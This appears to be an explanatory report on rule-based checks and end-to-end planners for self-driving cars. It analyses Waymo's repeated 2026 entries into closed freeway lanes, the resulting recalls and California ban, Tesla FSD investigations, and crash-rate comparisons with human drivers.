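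Yao and colleagues' ranking figures give an upper limit on how many points a policy loses by estimating its paths' scores imperfectly. One policy's average score would have risen from 91.9 to 94.5 if it had always taken the best of its top four paths instead of the one it ranked first, and to 96.1 with the best of its top 16. A real check would raise the score less, because it would have to choose without the true scores.

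Developers can use rules both in training and during driving. PLUTO's training penalises collisions and leaving the road, which added 0.4 points to its score in the 280 ordinary scenes. Checks during driving added another 1.9 points to the finished network's score. The comparison is uneven because the training penalties cover only those two faults, while the checks during driving cover more.

### Disagreement between two systems as a warning

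Engineers can run a modular stack and an end-to-end policy side by side and compare them, instead of checking a network with rules. Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer (2024), in *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection*, tried this on a research car at the Technical University of Munich. The modular stack drove, while the end-to-end network, a version of TransFuser++, received the same camera and laser data but could not steer. In their design, a large disagreement between the two counts as a sign of a corner case, and the car can respond by slowing down or coming to a safe stop.

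The detector compared the network with the modular stack on steering and speed. For steering, it measured the sideways distance between the two planned paths at each point along the road, then added the largest distance to the average. For speed, the network output one of four classes: OK, warning, pedestrian or brake. The detector raised an alarm if the class became more dangerous while the modular stack's target speed stayed the same or rose.

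The speed comparison worked in the main example, in which a pedestrian partly hidden by a tree stepped into the road on a private test track. The modular stack did not react correctly, and the safety driver had to brake. The network had switched to a more dangerous class, so the alarm could have slowed the car. The team could not trace the failure to any single module, which is a good reason to compare whole systems.

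The steering comparison found no corner cases. When the car passed a parked vehicle, the modular stack correctly moved out, but the network kept planning to stay in the middle of the lane. The network had learned mostly from a simulated driver that could not go round obstacles, so it had little training relevant to this manoeuvre. The disagreement could have led the detector to treat a routine overtake as an emergency.

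Kaljavesi and colleagues call the speed results promising, but they also saw missed cases and false alarms, and they did not count either. The false-alarm rate matters a lot when the target is rare. Suppose corner cases make up 0.03 percent of moments, and the detector catches all of them but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of ordinary moments. Only about 3 percent of its alarms would be real, and a car that braked at each one would endanger the traffic behind it.

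The method also misses any case where both systems make the same mistake. In this experiment they shared sensors, and some of the network's training labels came from the modular stack's object detector. An object the detector always missed would be missing from those labels too. Training the network on independent labels would make disagreement between the two systems more informative.

### Where checks fail, and what might help

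#### No good path to choose

The PLUTO paper acknowledges that the checks cannot help when all the proposed paths are unusable. Keeping more of the network's paths does not solve this, since paths with low confidence tend to be poor. The score was 93.6 with 20 or 30 paths and 93.0 with 40.

One remedy is to add candidates from another source, as RAD-LAD does with neighbouring lanes. Another is to let the rules influence the path while the network is still generating it. Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several steps. Engineers can write a penalty E for faults such as getting too close to a vehicle, and use it to push each step towards better paths:

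new probability of a path ∝ original probability × e^(−E)

A penalty of 2 makes a path about seven times less likely relative to one with no penalty. Adding penalties needs no retraining, and engineers can combine them. In one example, a penalty for collisions alone made the car leave the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind, and a second penalty for leaving the road kept the car on it. Zheng and colleagues show individual cases but not how much the penalties improve the average score. The method still depends on the network, because a path to which the network gives almost no probability remains unlikely.

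#### Errors in perception

PLUTO's checks had exact object positions in all these tests. On a real car, the network and the scorer would normally share one object list. If the detector misses a crate that has fallen off a lorry, the scorer approves a path through it. An independent check could use the raw laser returns to brake for anything solid in the way, including the crate, but it might also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag.

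Forecasts matter less in ordinary scenes. When Cheng and colleagues replaced PLUTO's learned forecasts with the assumption that everyone keeps their current speed and heading, its score fell from 93.6 to 92.8.

#### Rules that forbid the right manoeuvre

At a lane closure, a car may have to cross a solid line into the oncoming lane to get through. A checker built on nuPlan's rules, which penalise driving in the oncoming lane, would reject this correct manoeuvre and approve waiting.

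PLUTO adds 0.3 times the network's confidence to each plan's rule score, so the network can sometimes override the checks. When a van blocks the whole lane, PDM-Closed's rules give waiting 0.58 and a slow overtake 0.50. If the network's confidence is 0.3 for waiting and 0.7 for overtaking, the totals are 0.67 and 0.71, and the car overtakes. At a higher speed, the overtake's rule score drops to zero, and even full confidence can't raise its total above that of waiting. But the formula would also let the car break a rule it should have followed if the network were overconfident.

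RAD's answer is to lower the penalties when the way is blocked. Engineers could also rank the rules by priority, so that a lower rule only decides between paths that do equally well on every higher one. For a lane closure, the order might be:

1. Do not hit anyone or anything.
2. Stay out of the area where people are working.
3. Do not remain stuck.
4. Do not cross a solid line.

If the oncoming lane is clear, the car crosses the line, because crossing breaks only rule 4 while waiting breaks rule 3, which ranks higher. If another car is coming, crossing would break rule 1, so the first car waits. Unlike a weighted sum, this ranking never permits a collision for the sake of faster progress, and an engineer or regulator can read it.

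The wording of each rule is then critical. If rule 3 were "make as much progress as possible", the car would cross a solid line to gain half a metre. If rule 1 compared exact collision probabilities, the car would nearly always wait, because any movement adds a little risk. Each rule therefore needs a threshold for what counts as breaking it. To apply rule 3, the car must also tell a closed lane from a queue at a red light, which it cannot do from any ordering of the rules.

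## What have driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems shown on public roads?

A planner can steer a car into roadworks if it gives avoiding a closed lane lower priority than avoiding another danger. Waymo reported this kind of failure to US regulators in 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Such reports cover real cars with real sensors, which most benchmarks lack, but they include little detail about the cars' software.

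### What the companies say they run

Waymo described its design in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. One network merges camera, laser and radar readings into a list of objects and a set of learned features. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third network uses both outputs to forecast what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. A separate layer checks the paths. Training can pass errors back through the networks, as in an end-to-end policy, but Waymo keeps readable objects and road layouts between them. This mixture of the two designs is close to what General Motors proposes.

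Tesla describes its system as end-to-end. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software reached customers in early 2024. In the release notes, Tesla said that a single network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Cars kept using the older software on freeways until late that year. Tesla's current cars rely on cameras and have no laser scanner.

Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go taxi service in China, announced a large driving model called Apollo ADFM in 2024. The company says the model works with several layers of backup systems.

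These descriptions leave out most of what a comparison would need. Waymo has not published the criteria its checking layer applies, so outsiders can't tell how much of it engineers wrote by hand. Tesla calls its system "end-to-end", but the network may still have hand-written limits around it. All three companies keep changing their software, so a description may not match the version involved in a given incident.

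### The first thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Problems at roadworks began five months later. Waymo described the sequence of events in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, titled *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

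On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned freeway work zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' "awareness and response to freeway closures". On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

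In the United States, a recall can cover a software defect. Waymo owns all its cars, so it carried out this recall of 3,871 vehicles by sending them new code. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

The update improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and changed its operations to keep cars away from planned ones.

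### The autumn entries and California's ban

Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the later recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

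California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two incidents the DMV singled out. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Judging by the date, these cars are probably among the eight. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way.

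California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways covers both paid rides and testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. It kept driving on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

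Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to the Reuters report *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). At the end of November, Waymo's only protection was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

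Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number at 3,871, but that is the figure for the June recall, which covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recalls also cover the sixth generation. The two lists overlap heavily, so adding them would count many cars twice.

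### What failed at the closures

According to the June filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. Failing to recognise a closure is a perception problem, whereas recognising it and driving in anyway is a decision-making problem. The filing says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs, but it gives both causes for the seven Bay Area cars and does not say how many each one explains.

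A car can easily drive between traffic cones at speed. US federal guidance allows the spacing in feet between cones along a closed lane to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour, so on a 65 mph road they can stand 130 feet (40 metres) apart. A planner that treats each cone as a separate small obstacle has a clear path between them. If something in the open lane looks dangerous, the closed lane may even look like the safest place to go.

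The November filing, as quoted by Wilkins, also describes both faults, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo's other recent recalls involve similar problems, though in several the car had detected the hazard.

| Scene | What the car did | What appears to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Drove past the signs | Recognition |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Avoided another hazard by entering, or missed the closure | Recognition, response or both |
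| Flooded lanes on faster roads | Slowed but did not stop | Response |
| School buses with flashing lights | Stopped or began to, then drove on too early | Response |
| Intersections with an officer directing traffic | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | Possibly memory |

The flood and school-bus entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the last case, Reuters reports that a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. The car may not have retained the instruction after it lost sight of the officer. TransFuser++ made a similar mistake in simulation when it planned to stay in the oncoming lane after the cones had left its camera image.

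### Fixing one corner case at a time

Waymo changed something after each group of freeway entries, and each change preceded another group.

| Change in 2026 | Next reported entries |
|---|---|
| Better response to planned closures, after the April entries | Seven on 18 May |
| Software update, 16 to 29 June | Eight from 1 October to 6 November |
| Software update, 6 November | Three on 9 November |

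The April entries in Phoenix happened when cars missed ramp signs at planned closures, while the May entries in the Bay Area happened when cars crossed a line of cones from the next lane. A fix for the first problem would not necessarily solve the second. That explanation is less convincing for the autumn entries, because the June update was meant to address both recognition and priorities at freeway work zones in general.

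Koopman made a similar complaint after the June recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He counts freeway work zones as the third problem, after flooded roads and school buses, for which Waymo tried a quick fix, had more incidents and then issued a recall. He argues that Waymo should have started a rapid investigation, with a possible halt, after the first work-zone entry on 11 April. Five of the next entries came eight days later, so an immediate halt to freeway driving would have prevented them.

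The school-bus case supports him. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's late-2025 update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. NHTSA records that Waymo's interim measure for flooded roads was tighter weather limits and new map data. Limiting where a car may drive, as the freeway pause also does, works whether or not the car can recognise the hazard, but the company has to offer less service.

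The updates may still have helped. Eight entries in five weeks could be an improvement if Waymo's cars passed far more roadworks than in spring, but we don't know how many closures they passed correctly, or how many freeway miles they drove before and after June. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether there were no entries from July to September or whether those months fell outside the period Waymo reviewed.

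The entries are also not independent. All 13 in the June filing happened on three dates, and three more happened on 9 November. A fleet shares its software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next car to reach it probably will too. Raw counts are therefore a poor measure of how many different faults there are. A single unusual work zone can also put several cars among road workers in one night, unless Waymo detects the first entry quickly and diverts the rest.

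It is unclear from the filings whether engineers changed a hand-written rule, retrained a network or did both, so the filings are not direct evidence of which kind of planner is easier to repair. They do show that a system with learned models, structured outputs and a separate check can still fail in a kind of scene after its developer has tried to fix the problem.

### Tesla's record with a supervising driver

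Tesla's record is longer but harder to link to a particular design. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA began reviewing that remedy in April 2024, after identifying at least 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Like Waymo, Tesla had a recall that did not settle the problem, but Tesla's concerned driver attention, and much of the crash record behind it predates the company's end-to-end software.

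In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a woman on an Arizona freeway in strong sun glare. She had stopped to help at an earlier crash nearby. A crash site with people in the road is a classic corner case, but this collision happened before version 12 reached customers and a year before freeway driving moved to the end-to-end network. It is therefore evidence about Tesla's cameras and supervision, but not about its current planner.

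In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with FSD in use. By then, the end-to-end network was widely used. The agency had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Cars had reportedly driven through red lights and moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. If the reports are right, the system sometimes failed at red lights, a common situation in which IDM, the simplest rule-based planner, stops as long as the perception system identifies the light correctly.

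The 58 reports cannot be turned into a failure rate, because drivers who brake in time at a red light seldom file a complaint, and NHTSA's figures do not include the number of red lights at which FSD stopped correctly. Reports from work zones are incomplete in the same way. A Waymo taxi has nobody in the driving seat to stop it from entering a closed lane, but when FSD heads for the cones, an attentive owner steers away and the event usually leaves no public record.

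Tesla's own taxi service would be easier to compare if the company disclosed what happened in its crashes. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes there to NHTSA but withheld the descriptions as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether another driver hit a stationary Tesla or the Tesla misjudged a scene.

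NHTSA's standing order on crashes also sets different reporting rules for the two kinds of system. Developers of driverless cars must report even minor collisions if the damage exceeds a small threshold. Crashes involving driver assistance must be reported mainly when they are severe, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. Comparing the number of reports would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

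### Two roadworks crashes in China

A supervising driver helps only if there is time to react. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province, and three people died. According to Xiaomi, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision as it approached a closure that diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over, but the car hit the barrier seconds later. Its last recorded speed was 97 km/h.

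At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and act travels 64 metres before braking starts. Here the system detected something, but too late for the handover to work. A planner that slowed at the first warning sign would have given the driver more time. Waymo's June update was supposed to do this once a car detected a possible work zone.

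In August 2025, a driverless Baidu taxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was unhurt. Press reports did not establish whether the car failed to detect the barriers or planned a bad path around them, so the public does not know which component caused the fall, as with Waymo's "and/or" wording.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its record at freeway closures. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

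Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of crashes in Waymo's mandatory reports to NHTSA by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, and calculated a human crash rate for the same places and the same kinds of road and vehicle. They compared crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury, because human drivers often don't report minor bumps.

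Waymo's rate was significantly lower on all three measures. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). The study found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. Waymo's researchers chose the comparison, but the crash reports are public, and modest errors in the human benchmark could not explain a reduction this large.

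The result is only weak evidence about freeway roadworks, because the data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers. The later figures of 95 and 82 percent cover more driving, but most of it was probably still on ordinary streets. The crash rate also doesn't count the 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn, because none caused a crash.

The absence of collisions does not make the entries safe. If the 24 entries were independent, that record would still be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12 percent per entry, at 95 percent confidence. The entries came in clusters, so the evidence is weaker still. The people most at risk are road workers on foot, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Waymo's claim that its cars crash far less than human drivers and the DMV's claim that their freeway driving was a hazard can both be true.

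#### Tesla's figures measure something else

In November 2025, Tesla reported that drivers using FSD traveled about 5 million miles between major collisions, against about 700,000 for US drivers overall. That is 86 percent fewer major collisions per mile, which looks similar to Waymo's figures for cars with nobody at the wheel, but Tesla's figure reflects the car and a human driver together.

If FSD alone would have a major collision every 100,000 miles and drivers prevented 98 of every 100, the published figure would still be one in 5 million miles. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Tesla's average. Owners also choose when to use FSD and can switch it off in a confusing work zone, which removes some of the hardest miles from its record. The US average includes older cars that lack automatic emergency braking.

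### Why the road record cannot separate the designs

Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than their planners. Waymo's cars have laser scanners and radar, use detailed maps, stay within chosen areas and can get advice from remote staff. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone and is sold to private owners, who use it on roads across the country. If Waymo has fewer crashes, any of these differences could be the reason. The freeway entries don't show which type of planner is better either, because a missed ramp sign would cause either a rule-based or a learned planner to fail.

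The companies don't fit cleanly into the rule-based and end-to-end categories. Waymo's neural networks are trained together and generate the cars' paths, so its failures at road closures can't be attributed to hand-written rules. Tesla changed its design during the period its record covers, and the public crash data don't include enough detail to match every crash to the old or new design. Mobileye argues for redundant components because it expects separate checks to catch errors, but at the Bay Area closures Waymo's check either approved the paths or did not prevent the cars from following them.

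The simulations at least tested different planners on the same work zones. A comparable road test would need the same car, sensors and closures, with only the planner changed. Waymo could approximate this by replaying its recordings of the 24 entries through several planners and publishing how many planners stayed out of the closed lanes. It would also have to replay closures its cars handled correctly, because a planner that stopped at every cone would stay out of the closed lanes too.
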